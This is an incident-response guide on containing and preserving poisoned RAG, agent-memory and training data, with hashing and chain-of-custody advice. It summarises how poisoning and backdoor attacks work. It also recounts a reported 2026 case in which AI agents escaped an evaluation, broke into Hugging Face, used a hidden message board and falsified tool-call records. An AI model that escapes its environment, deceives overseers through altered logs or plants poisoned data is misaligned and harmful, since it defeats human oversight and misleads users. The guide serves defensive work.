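# Preserving evidence and quarantining poisoned data after an AI incident

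## Poisoned records and why evidence and containment conflict

A poisoned record is a document, memory entry or training example that someone has planted or altered so that an AI system misbehaves when using it. Poisoned records are one kind of harmful record, a term that covers anything the system must stop using, including illegal or false material that no attacker planted. People responding to an incident have to stop the system from using harmful records (containment) and keep those records as they found them, so that they can work out the cause and prove it to others (preservation of evidence). Deleting the records is the quickest way to contain them, but it destroys the evidence. Quarantine is an attempt to do both by making a record unusable by the system while keeping it intact for examination and possible return.

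### Where stored data enters an AI system

A language model on its own answers from its weights, the numbers set during training. Many systems add a document store. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the store and gives the model the best matches along with the question. To prepare the store, software splits each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An encoder, usually a smaller model, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The embeddings go into a vector index, a data structure that finds the stored embeddings nearest to a given one. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, the index returns the nearest few chunks, and the model writes its answer with those chunks in its input.

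A poisoned text must therefore meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. It must be similar enough to the question to be among the retrieved chunks, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. They built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that carries the false answer. They added five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, assuming that the attacker could neither see the store nor query the search component. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. However, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. A large store is therefore poor protection, because the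 poisoned texts only have to outnumber the correct ones among the few chunks that reach the model.

Something close to this already happens outside laboratories. Gizmodo reported that tests by the security company Aurascape found scammers planting fake customer-service phone numbers on review sites and compromised web pages, in wording that matched likely questions. The AI search services Perplexity and Google AI Overviews repeated some of the numbers because they had retrieved the planted text, though the models themselves were sound. Gizmodo made a quick attempt to reproduce this and failed.

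The second place is agent memory, the records that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) writes during its work and reads back in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning by this route, describes the process as two operations. When session t ends, the system computes a new memory M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t)), where τ(t) is the full record of the session and U is however the product extracts and merges information. Before each session, the system retrieves entries from the memory left by the previous one. Anything the agent read in session t is part of τ(t), so a single visit to a poisoned web page can create a memory entry that comes back in later sessions. By then the page may be gone, and the entry may be the only copy of its contents.

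Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this for advertising. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These figures count attempts, and how often they worked varied by assistant and over time.

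The third place is the training set, where a poisoned record changes the model's weights. The model does not need the record after that, so removing it from the training set does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor was a crude one that disrupts the model's output, and subtler attacks may need more documents.

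### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A retailer runs a customer support assistant on RAG. The assistant's document store holds 200,000 chunks, and it retrieves 5 for each question. It takes 3,000 questions an hour, of which 30 are about refunds. An automatic feed from a supplier then adds 3 documents that look like ordinary help pages about refunds but contain false bank details. Software splits the documents into 12 chunks, and the assistant starts giving 24 wrong answers an hour.

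The 12 chunks make up 0.006% of the store, and the 24 wrong answers make up 0.8% of an hour's answers. Anyone watching average answer quality would see almost no change, even though four in five customers who ask about a refund get false bank details.

Each question has 5 places for retrieved chunks. If the majority condition holds here, 2 poisoned chunks are enough to override 1 chunk with the correct instructions, and 3 are enough whatever the other 2 places hold. The supplier feed has delivered 12 poisoned chunks. If a responder removes only the 5 behind one bad answer, the other 7 can move up into the vacant places.

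### What deletion destroys

Suppose the retailer's engineers delete the 3 documents and the 12 chunks as soon as they find them. If nothing else in the system has copied the text, the wrong answers stop. But the engineers have also deleted the exact bank details, which a bank or the police would need to trace the money, and any note stored with the documents of which feed they came through and when. The answer log becomes less useful too. A good log lists the identifiers of the chunks that the assistant retrieved for each answer, but once the chunks are deleted, nobody can use those identifiers to look up the text. The retailer can then no longer show which customers received the false details because of these documents and which got a wrong answer for some other reason. Leaving everything in place preserves all of this evidence, but the assistant continues to give 24 wrong answers an hour,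 or 576 a day.

Responders need the records too, not just courts and regulators, because in the first hours they often do not know whether they are dealing with an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a wrong answer reported by a user may come from a flaw in the model's training, with no poisoned text involved. They also warn that a search for poison in a store of millions of texts can wrongly flag good ones. Deleting the suspect texts would make either mistake permanent. The retailer also needs to know that the poisoned documents came through the supplier feed, because the same feed could deliver 3 more tomorrow.

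Published guidance calls for both purging poisoned data and preserving evidence, sometimes on the same page. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from an open project under the standards body OASIS, has one table for containment, eradication and recovery. It lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history for models with memory, and removing the data and rebuilding the embeddings for poisoned data. The same table calls for "forensic copies before containment" and for containment "without destroying evidence". Copying first and purging afterwards would satisfy both demands, but copying takes time. In the retailer's case, every hour spent copying before anyone blocks anything leaves another 24 customers with false bank details. Responders can avoid the conflict by treating taking data out of use and deleting it as separate steps.

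### Three meanings of "removed"

An engineer who reports having removed a record may mean any of these:

- The record is no longer retrieved: searches do not return it.
- It is no longer influencing behaviour: the system acts as it would if it had never held the record.
- It is no longer existing: no copy of its contents survives anywhere, backups included.

A record can stop being retrieved and still exist. Much of the confusion comes from the word "delete", which covers two operations. Soft deletion marks a record as deleted or invalid but leaves its contents on disk. Hard deletion removes the contents, or encrypts them and destroys the key. Vector databases commonly use soft deletion because it keeps searches fast. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) soft-deleted 500 embeddings from the database ChromaDB. The query interface no longer returned them,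 but the researchers read all 500 back from the underlying files.

Marking a record invalid does not guarantee that a system will stop returning it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found agent-memory systems that returned records marked invalid and ranked them above their replacements.

Conversely, a deleted record can keep influencing an agent's answers through a summary made from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the system build a summary of its memory, and then deleted the original record. One direct question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, compared with none for agents that had never seen it. The summary copied the source text word for word, which makes recovery easy, so this rate is not an estimate for commercial products. In *MemPoison* (2026), by contrast, deleting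 the poisoned entry from the store and retrieving again turned more than 90% of the poisoned responses back into clean ones. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a derived copy survived the deletion in the first experiment but not in the second, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

Applied to the retailer's 12 chunks, the common responses come out as follows.

| What the engineers do | Still retrieved? | Still influencing answers? | Still existing? |
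|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft deletion of the chunks | No, if the search software respects the mark | Possibly, through summaries or trained models | Yes, until the database reclaims the space |
| Hard deletion of the documents and chunks | No | Possibly, by the same routes | Only in derived copies and backups |
| Successful quarantine | No | No | Yes, in a separate store |

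Quarantine aims for the first two properties without the third. Soft deletion is easier, but it preserves the contents only incidentally, in a working database that may overwrite them at its next clean-up.

In 2012, well before RAG, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described personal data that an organisation had put "beyond use" without deleting it. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012), the organisation had to have no intention of using the data, give no other organisation access, protect it properly, and commit to deleting it permanently once that became technically feasible. A quarantine could adopt the first three conditions almost unchanged, but not the commitment to delete, because a quarantined record may have to be returned to service or submitted to a court.

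### How this differs from quarantining malware

Antivirus software has long offered the same choice. In Microsoft's *Antivirus and antimalware software*, a help page for Windows users, "remove" deletes a suspect file, while "quarantine" moves it to a safe location and blocks it from running; the user can restore it later. Groot and Schamper (2023), in *Reverse, Reveal, Recover*, analyzed the quarantine folder of Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and found that Defender keeps the whole file in encrypted form, with a separate entry on when, why and how it caught the file. Defender also preserves the tag that Windows attaches to downloads, which can show where the file came from. The folder is especially useful to investigators when intruders have wiped the system's event logs but overlooked the folder. A quarantine for data records can work the same way, keeping the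 records unaltered in a separate place, with a description of them and a way to restore them.

Quarantine does not make poisoned text safe as easily as it does malware. A malicious program does its damage by running, and an operating system can refuse to run it, so Microsoft can tell users that a quarantined file poses no risk and can stay there as long as they like. A poisoned text only needs to be read by a model to do damage. An analyst who pastes the retailer's 12 chunks into an AI assistant and asks for a summary has exposed another model to the poison. The Coalition for Secure AI warns more generally that AI-based forensic tools can themselves become targets, and suggests running them in isolated environments.

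Text also spreads because the system copies it during normal operation, whereas some malware copies itself. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the places where a single memory item can leave derivatives: dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records. At the retailer, 3 documents have become 12 chunks and 12 embeddings, and if the assistant summarises its conversations or the company trains on its chat logs, the false bank details have spread further. Searching by hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, will find exact copies of the chunks but miss a summary that gives the same account number in a new sentence. To find reworded copies, responders need the lineage, which is the set of links from a source document to everything derived from it.

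Finally, a poisoned text may look normal. Some earlier attacks on retrieval used strings of random characters, which stand out. Zou and colleagues used meaningful prose instead, and filters that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability did not stop it well enough. The false account number in the retailer's case is even harder to detect because it has the same form as a real one. A scanner without the company's genuine bank details has nothing to compare it with.

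## What to block and what to copy in the first hours

The retailer's responders start with one complaint from a customer who asked the support assistant about a refund and got bank details that are not the company's. They can look up that answer in the log and find the 5 chunks the assistant used for it. They do not yet know how many other chunks are poisoned or how many customers have had wrong answers, and they must decide whether to block or copy first.

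### Copy first or block first

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, and there is a good case for that order. A copy made before anyone touches the system shows it as it was when it misbehaved. If responders then make a mistake, such as purging the wrong documents, they can go back to the copy. Investigators who find something odd in the copy can also rule out the response as its cause.

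Taking a full snapshot before blocking anything delays the block. Suppose the retailer needs 45 minutes to take a full snapshot, which is a copy of the document store, vector index and logs fixed at one moment. At 24 wrong answers an hour, or 0.4 a minute, the system would give 0.4 × 45 = 18 more wrong answers before the block. The engineers could instead start with a read-time filter, which withholds listed records at retrieval, before they reach the model. If they built the filter beforehand, they can switch it on in 2 minutes, during which the system would give 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or about 1, wrong answer. The snapshot can then take as long as necessary.

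The filter doesn't change stored data, so a snapshot started 2 minutes after it goes on captures the same 12 chunks, embeddings and existing logs. If the retailer copied the data first, 18 more customers would receive false bank details, and the retailer would gain almost no extra evidence.

Much of the conflict arises because "containment" covers such different actions. In the Coalition's table, it includes emergency prompt filters and rate limits, which leave stored data alone, as well as resets and purges, which destroy it. Copying the data first is right before a reset or purge, but it only delays a filter.

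In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), a best-practice document for ordinary computer intrusions, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) tell administrators to block any outside means of changing the evidence before collecting it. They wanted to preserve evidence rather than protect customers, but their reasoning also fits the retailer's supplier feed. If the feed mirrors the supplier's site and the attacker takes the 3 documents down, the next synchronisation may delete them from the retailer's store. Freezing the feed prevents this. It also makes the snapshot more consistent, because copying the store takes 45 minutes and a copy made while the store is changing can mix records from different moments.

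The same document warns that cutting a machine off from the network can trigger a program that wipes the evidence. A poisoned text has no such program, but the person who planted it may notice that the assistant has stopped repeating the false details and then remove the evidence. The retailer should therefore save the supplier's original pages within minutes of switching on the filter.

Copying first is still better in some cases. If nobody is using the data yet, as with a training set waiting for next month's run, the delay harms no one. If the copy is quick, the delay hardly matters. The retailer would give one wrong answer during a 2.5-minute copy, and exporting the 5 known chunks takes seconds, so an engineer can do it while setting up the filter. If the only available block would destroy evidence, such as a restart that clears an agent's working state, responders should copy that state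 first unless the harm is too serious to allow a delay. If an agent is sending payments to the wrong account, for example, responders should stop it by whatever means they have, even if they lose the working state.

When a system is harming people, responders usually apply a reversible block first, then copy the stored data before changing any of it.

The 2-minute figure assumes that the filter covers all 12 chunks, but after one complaint the responders know of only 5, and the system can retrieve the other 7 instead. A broader filter is safer at this stage. If each chunk records its source, the engineers can block everything the supplier feed has delivered since the last day they know the refund answers were right. This will also block some good pages, but the retailer can restore them as it verifies them.

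### What each block costs

A read-time filter is one of several blocks, and not every system has one ready. The times in this table are assumptions for the retailer's case.

| Block | Time to take effect | Service lost | Effect on the wrong answers | Evidence altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-time filter | About 2 minutes if already built | The withheld pages | Stops them if it covers all 12 chunks | None in the store |
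| Frozen ingestion | A few minutes | New documents have to wait | None, but no more poisoned documents arrive | None, and it prevents overwriting |
| Switch to an older index | Minutes if a copy is loaded, hours if engineers must restore one | Everything added since that copy | Stops them if the copy predates the delivery | None, if engineers keep the current index |
| Tools disabled | A few minutes | The assistant can answer but not act | None, but it cannot carry out harmful actions | Possibly actions waiting in a queue |
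| Full shutdown | A few minutes | All 3,000 questions an hour | Stops them | Open sessions, memory contents and temporary files |

Freezing ingestion and disabling tools won't stop the 24 wrong answers an hour, so the retailer needs to combine them with another block. Freezing ingestion is worth doing in every case because it has few drawbacks and protects the evidence.

A filter at the point of retrieval leaves some gaps. If the retailer caches answers and reuses them for repeated questions, customers can still get a false answer from the cache. A conversation that began before the filter went on may already contain the false details, and the system sends those earlier messages back to the model with each new one. The engineers should copy the cache before bypassing it, and save any open conversations about refunds before closing them. They should also set the filter to log every chunk it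 withholds, along with the question, which will help the retailer work out later whom the attack reached.

To switch to an older index, the retailer needs to know when the poisoning began. If it has changed embedding models since building that index, it has to switch back to the old model too, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. Someone also has to make sure that no clean-up job deletes the newer index once it is out of service, because that index contains the evidence.

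A full shutdown prevents 24 wrong answers an hour but also blocks 2,976 correct ones. It is also the block most likely to destroy evidence, and Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting down until evidence collection is complete. However, a shutdown works even when responders don't know what is wrong.

If the retailer has no filter, a simpler fallback is to send refund questions to staff. The Coalition for Secure AI lists gating high-risk features and adding human review among its containment measures. Staff would handle 30 questions an hour, which would stop all 24 wrong answers without anyone needing to know which chunks are poisoned. This depends on software that can recognise refund questions, even when they are worded unusually.

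Getting permission can take longer than any of these steps. In the Coalition's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal and compliance staff have to be consulted. At three in the morning, this process could easily use up the 45 minutes. The retailer can authorise its on-call engineer in advance to use any block that leaves stored data unchanged, and require full approval only for shutdowns and deletions. Legal advice matters more for those, partly because some laws limit how far a company may alter a system before it informs the authorities.

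### The missing step in the sample playbooks

People under pressure tend to follow the written procedure, so they are likely to skip any step it omits. The Coalition's framework includes sample playbooks, which list steps in a machine-readable format that staff or software can carry out. Three of the playbooks deal with poisoned memory or retrieval data.

| Playbook | Isolation | Review | Change to the data |
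|---|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Suspend access to the poisoned part of memory and isolate the session | Compare suspect entries with earlier harmless ones | Delete or relabel the entries, and retrain or reset the agent if necessary |
| Poisoned tags (labels that affect what a search returns) | Take the item out of the vector index temporarily | Check the tags by hand | Remove or revise the tags and rebuild the index |
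| Memory and retrieval poisoning with a hidden trigger | Quarantine the suspect entries | Inspect the agent's memory | Purge the contaminated records and update the index |

None of the three playbooks includes a step for copying and hashing the records before changing them. In the memory playbook, the alert to analysts is supposed to include a memory snapshot, but no earlier step takes one. All three end with an entry in an incident log, when the original records may already be gone. Revising the tags also destroys evidence, though less than deletion does, because it overwrites the poisoned versions.

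These playbooks are samples, and the framework's own table calls for forensic copies and a chain of custody (the record of who held or handled each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it). But a team that automated the playbooks as written would skip both. The fix is simple because each playbook already puts isolation before any change to the data, so the missing step can go right after isolation. At the retailer, an engineer would export the 3 documents, the 12 chunks and their embeddings, hash each item, and list them all in a manifest of preserved items before the team went on to the review.

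The same step should capture the lineage of each document, because responders will need it to tell whether they have repaired the cause of a harmful event or only stopped the event. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. They argue that responders cannot tell the two apart from a test showing that the attack no longer works, unless someone keeps tracking the stored records involved and whatever the agent has derived from them. They found that research concentrates on blocking and local containment, with little evidence on repairing derived records.

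To make that tracking possible, responders should quarantine the data and record its lineage before deleting it, even when they feel sure that they have found everything. If the retailer deletes the chunks without recording their text, identifiers and links, and a summary containing a strange account number turns up a month later, nobody can check whether it came from the same source.

### What to collect, and in what order

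Once the block is on, the responders should first copy whatever will disappear soonest. Brezinski and Killalea call this the order of volatility. Their example for a typical computer starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and running processes, temporary files, the disk, logs kept on other machines, and archives. They expect responders to work out the order for each system involved, including an AI system. The following order would suit a system like the retailer's, though the details depend on how long it keeps each kind of record.

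| What to copy, soonest lost first | Why it matters | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions, with their working files and pending tool calls | They may be the only record of what an agent is doing now | The end of the session, or a restart |
| Cached answers and search results | They show what customers received without a new search | Expiry, often within hours |
| Agent memory | It may contain the only copy of a page that has since gone | The update after the next session |
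| The source feed and the original pages | They show what the supplier delivered, and when | The next edit by the supplier or the attacker |
| Prompts, raw outputs, tool calls, and retrieved chunk identifiers with scores | They connect each wrong answer to the chunks behind it | Log rotation, the routine deletion of old logs |
| Access logs for the store, the feed and administrator accounts | They show who or what wrote the records | Log rotation |
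| Documents, chunks, embeddings and the vector index | They are the poisoned records and their surroundings | Re-indexing and clean-up jobs |
| The system prompt, and the versions of the model, embedding model and index | Nobody can reproduce the fault without them | The next release, or a provider retiring a model |
| Training sets, checkpoints and backups | They show how far the poison has spread | Retention limits |

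Raw outputs are on the list because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, a model will not generally produce the same output twice, even from the same question and system prompt. An investigator who has only the customer's question may never reproduce the false account number. If the retailer's website shortens answers or adds links before showing them, the investigator needs both the model's raw output and the final text the customer read.

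The chunk identifiers show which passages the model received, and the similarity scores show why the search picked them. If the poisoned chunks scored far above the genuine help pages on one common wording of a refund question, but no better than average on others, that would suggest somebody wrote them with that wording in mind. The scores are hard to interpret without the embedding model and index version that produced them. The Coalition's list of important log fields, which is not meant to be complete, includes the retrieved documents and the model version but not the retrieval scores, embedding model or index version. The retailer should log all three.

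Other items help rule out innocent explanations. The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, would show whether an employee had typed in an old account number. Access logs would show whether the documents came through the supplier feed or whether someone inside the company uploaded them and labelled them as the supplier's.

Much of the evidence that disappears quickly is small. The retailer's assistant gives 72,000 answers a day with 5 chunks each, which makes 360,000 pairs of identifiers and scores. At 50 bytes per pair, that is 18 megabytes, which an engineer can copy in seconds while the 45-minute snapshot runs. Brezinski and Killalea also advise collecting evidence before analysing it, and analysing a second copy so that the examination does not alter the first. If engineers first spend an hour reading the chunks to find out what happened, other evidence may expire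 in that time.

### Jobs to suspend

Most of the losses in the table need no attacker. Scheduled software causes them, and it will go on doing so through the incident unless someone intervenes. The retailer should suspend:

- log rotation, and retention rules that delete old conversations
- synchronisation with the supplier and other outside sources
- scheduled re-indexing and re-embedding, and index compaction, the clean-up that reclaims space from deleted records
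- jobs that summarise, merge or expire agent memories
- automatic restarts and scaling that discard containers, the temporary environments in which agents run
- rotation of backups
- automatic deletion of documents that a scanner flags
- scheduled training on chat logs, which could carry the false details into a model

Suspending log rotation can fill the disk and stop logging altogether. Copying the logs to separate storage avoids this. Logging should stay on, because records from the hours after the block are also evidence. The engineer should write down each job's old setting and the time of the change, so that someone can restore the setting later.

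Some of these jobs run on other companies' systems. If an outside provider hosts the model and deletes its request logs after a fixed period, the retailer can only ask it to keep them, and should do so on the first day. No one can recover data that a system deleted long ago or never logged. The Coalition advises setting retention goals when designing the system. If the retailer keeps its retrieval logs for 7 days and the first complaint arrives on the tenth day, it can no longer trace the earliest wrong answers to their chunks.

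### Recording the response itself

General security guidance does not specify whether to block or copy first, but it does cover the integrity of the evidence. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which sets out outcomes to achieve instead of a fixed sequence of steps. One outcome, reproduced in Cloudaware's *RS.AN-07*, is that an organisation collects incident data along with metadata, such as the source and time of collection, and protects its integrity through chain-of-custody procedures. Another, summarised in myctrl.tools' *RS.AN-6*, requires responders to record their own actions and makes the incident lead responsible for preserving the integrity of that record.

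The block can lead to the second outcome, just as the copying can. If an engineer turns on the filter at 10:02 and nobody records it, an investigator who sees the false answers stop then may conclude that the attacker withdrew the documents. The note should give the time, the engineer's name and the exact rule. Brezinski and Killalea add that responders should record how far each system's clock differs from universal time. If the supplier's and retailer's clocks differ by a few minutes, an answer could appear to come before the document that caused it.

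The person keeping these notes may know little about AI. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is written for security practitioners in general and doesn't require a deep understanding of the technology. Such a practitioner will know how to copy a disk but may not think to save a similarity score or the version of an embedding model. The retailer's procedure should therefore list each item with its location and the command that exports it. Brezinski and Killalea also recommend procedures that leave as few decisions as possible to the moment of collection and that teams have tested beforehand.

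### Evidence in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of the evidence investigators had was of the kinds listed above (agent transcripts, stored files, server contents and model checkpoints), though the incident did not involve data poisoning.

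OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an earlier response, on 5 July, after agents had compromised a server that supplied them with software packages. Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which is a sound order. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents had been using the server as a message board, and the activity that led to the break-in began on 8 July. Preserving the evidence was not enough, because the people deciding whether to restart did not know the most important fact it contained.

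The second response, on 20 July, shows the value of copying files before removing them. OpenAI's responders preserved and removed files that the agents had left in an account on an outside service. They found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files and contacted the company the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, it would have lost one of the clues that linked the two investigations.

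OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked from two main bodies of evidence. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct much of what had happened, but the records had several weaknesses:

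- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Gaps.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, in part because containers had reset. The investigators believed that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.
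- **Faked entries.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so that the command on record was not the one that ran. The cases found were small experiments and easy to spot.
- **A late copy.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that ran it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the record, but could not rule it out.

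A transcript is unreliable evidence if the agent can alter what goes into it, so responders also need logs from places the agent cannot write to, such as network equipment or a separate logging server. The late copy is the best support in this case for copying early. But the alert that led to OpenAI's response first reached the company on 19 July, so even copying everything immediately after the alert would have been too late. Regular automatic snapshots to storage the agents could not reach would have left less doubt.

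The investigators' access was also limited. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise the report significantly. The retailer could make the same mistake by saving only the answers that customers complained about. It should keep every answer from the period, because nobody yet knows which ones will matter.

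OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and withdrawn it from research use, including by its own staff. This kept a dangerous model secure, but it meant the investigators could not run experiments on it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in, to analyse the transcripts because there was too much text for three people to read. It made errors that they missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

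Their brief did not include tracing how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether specific training runs caused such behaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Evidence saved in the first hours has to last at least that long. The retailer may lose its old training sets and backups before an investigator asks for them if it copies its logs but leaves those files on a 30-day deletion schedule.

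## Hashes, manifests and chain of custody

An investigator may open the retailer's evidence months after the incident, when several people have copied, moved and examined it. The investigator needs to check that the 12 chunks match what the engineer exported on the first morning, so responders hash each item when they collect it, list the hashes in a manifest, and record everyone who handles the evidence afterwards.

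### What a hash proves

SHA-256, the usual choice, is a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the false account number gives a completely different one. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the investigator hashes a chunk and gets the value in the manifest, the chunk is the same as when the engineer hashed it. US courts accept a certified comparison of hashes as one way to authenticate a copy.

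Responders should avoid the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, because researchers have made different files that share a hash under each. With MD5, an attacker could prepare a harmless page and a poisoned one with the same hash, and swap them later.

A matching hash doesn't prove that an item was authentic when it was hashed. OpenAI copied its agents' message board on 20 July, after some agents had gained the ability to edit it. A hash taken that day could show that nobody has changed the copy since, but could not rule out edits on 19 July.

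Matching hashes don't prove that the collection is complete. If an engineer exports only 11 of 12 chunks, all 11 hashes will match without revealing that one chunk is missing. The engineer should therefore record the query that selected the chunks and the number of chunks it returned. Hashes also can't show whether a chunk is harmful, since a poisoned chunk and a genuine help page both have valid hashes.

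### Five hashes for one chunk

Producing a chunk takes several steps. The supplier's file arrives, software extracts the text, other software splits it and attaches metadata (labels such as the source and date), and an encoder computes the embedding. Each step's output can change while the others stay the same.

| What to hash | What its hash helps to establish | An example of a change to it alone |
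|---|---|---|
| Original file bytes | Whether this is the file the supplier sent | Someone opens and re-saves the file |
| Extracted text | What the extraction software read in the file | A new software version reads a table differently |
| Chunk text | Which words the model received | Someone edits the passage in the database |
| Metadata | Which source, date and tags the system held | Someone relabels an upload as a supplier document |
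| Stored embedding | Why the search picked the chunk | Someone replaces the numbers so that refund questions find it |

A single hash over all five would change in every one of these cases without showing which had happened. With separate hashes, if the original file and extracted text still match the manifest but the chunk text doesn't, the investigator can set the supplier aside for now and look at the splitting software and at whoever can write to the database. The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because the chunk would look normal to anyone reading it.

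In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested a system that records a hash at every stage, from text extraction to the model's final assessment. The system processed 337 public documents on blood glucose meters. Suzuki repeated the run with interruptions, in different orders and on a second machine with the same model of graphics processor, and every hash matched. When he removed a safeguard against variation from one stage at a time, only that stage's output changed. This is a preprint by one author about his own company's system, but it shows that hashes at each stage can locate a change.

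It also shows why responders should preserve the extracted text rather than rely on extracting it again. When 16 documents were processed at once without the safeguard, the text changed for 13 of the 42 documents that contained scanned pages.

### Why a recomputed embedding may not match

If an investigator checks a stored embedding by running the chunk through the same encoder and comparing hashes, the hashes may differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

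Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so the order of additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An encoder performs a huge number of such additions, and different processors group them differently.

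In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) ran the same code and encoder on a Windows PC and a MacBook, which have different types of processor. He printed the first five numbers of one embedding from each machine, and all five pairs differed. The numbers in the first pair both round to −0.0637 and differ by about 0.00000003. The two embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A search would treat them as almost identical, but their hashes would be completely different. This is a small demonstration by one developer.

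Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three encoders five times in each of eight configurations. Each encoder produced identical embeddings in all five runs of a configuration, but changing the numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each number) always changed the embeddings. These results are compatible with Gudur's, because Gudur changed the machine, while Wang and colleagues kept the configuration fixed in their repeated runs.

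A busy server can give different results for the same input even on fixed hardware. Servers process several requests together as a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may group its additions differently when the batch size changes. The result for one chunk can then depend on what other users sent at the same moment. Suzuki found that embeddings varied unless the server was set up to prevent this, and that outputs changed with the model of graphics processor.

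The engineer should therefore export the stored embedding and hash those exact bits. To check whether the embedding belongs to the chunk, the investigator can recompute it and see whether the two nearly match. A small difference is not evidence of tampering, but it doesn't rule it out. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied the same problem in compressed model files, where harmless rounding differences also occur. Their statistical test could tell these differences from scattered tampering above a certain amount, but it missed a small, targeted change.

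Answers are even harder to regenerate. Suzuki repeatedly sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial language model deployments, and none returned the same output every time for all 70. The retailer should therefore hash the logged answers too.

### Rules for getting the same hash

The same information can produce different hashes if it is formatted differently. For example, one engineer might write a chunk's metadata as `{"source":"supplier feed","chunk":7}` and another might write `{"chunk": 7, "source": "supplier feed"}`. Both are valid in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and they mean the same thing. But the bytes differ, so the hashes do too, and an opposing lawyer could present the mismatch as a sign of tampering.

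The solution is canonical serialisation, a fixed set of rules for turning information into bytes. RFC 8785, a published scheme for JSON, sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and allows only one way of writing each number. It doesn't change the contents of text fields, so the retailer still needs its own rules for values such as dates. Recording all times in UTC and in one format is enough for most purposes.

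Embeddings also need a hashing rule. If the retailer's encoder produces 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, the engineer hashes 3,072 bytes, and the manifest should give the order of the numbers and of the bytes within each number. Exporting the numbers as rounded decimals would lose some of the bits.

These rules are for records that responders write themselves. Responders should hash the supplier's file and the chunk text exactly as found, because software that standardises text may remove evidence of an attack, such as invisible characters or letters from another alphabet that look like English ones. If they want a standardised version for searching, they can make a second copy and hash it separately.

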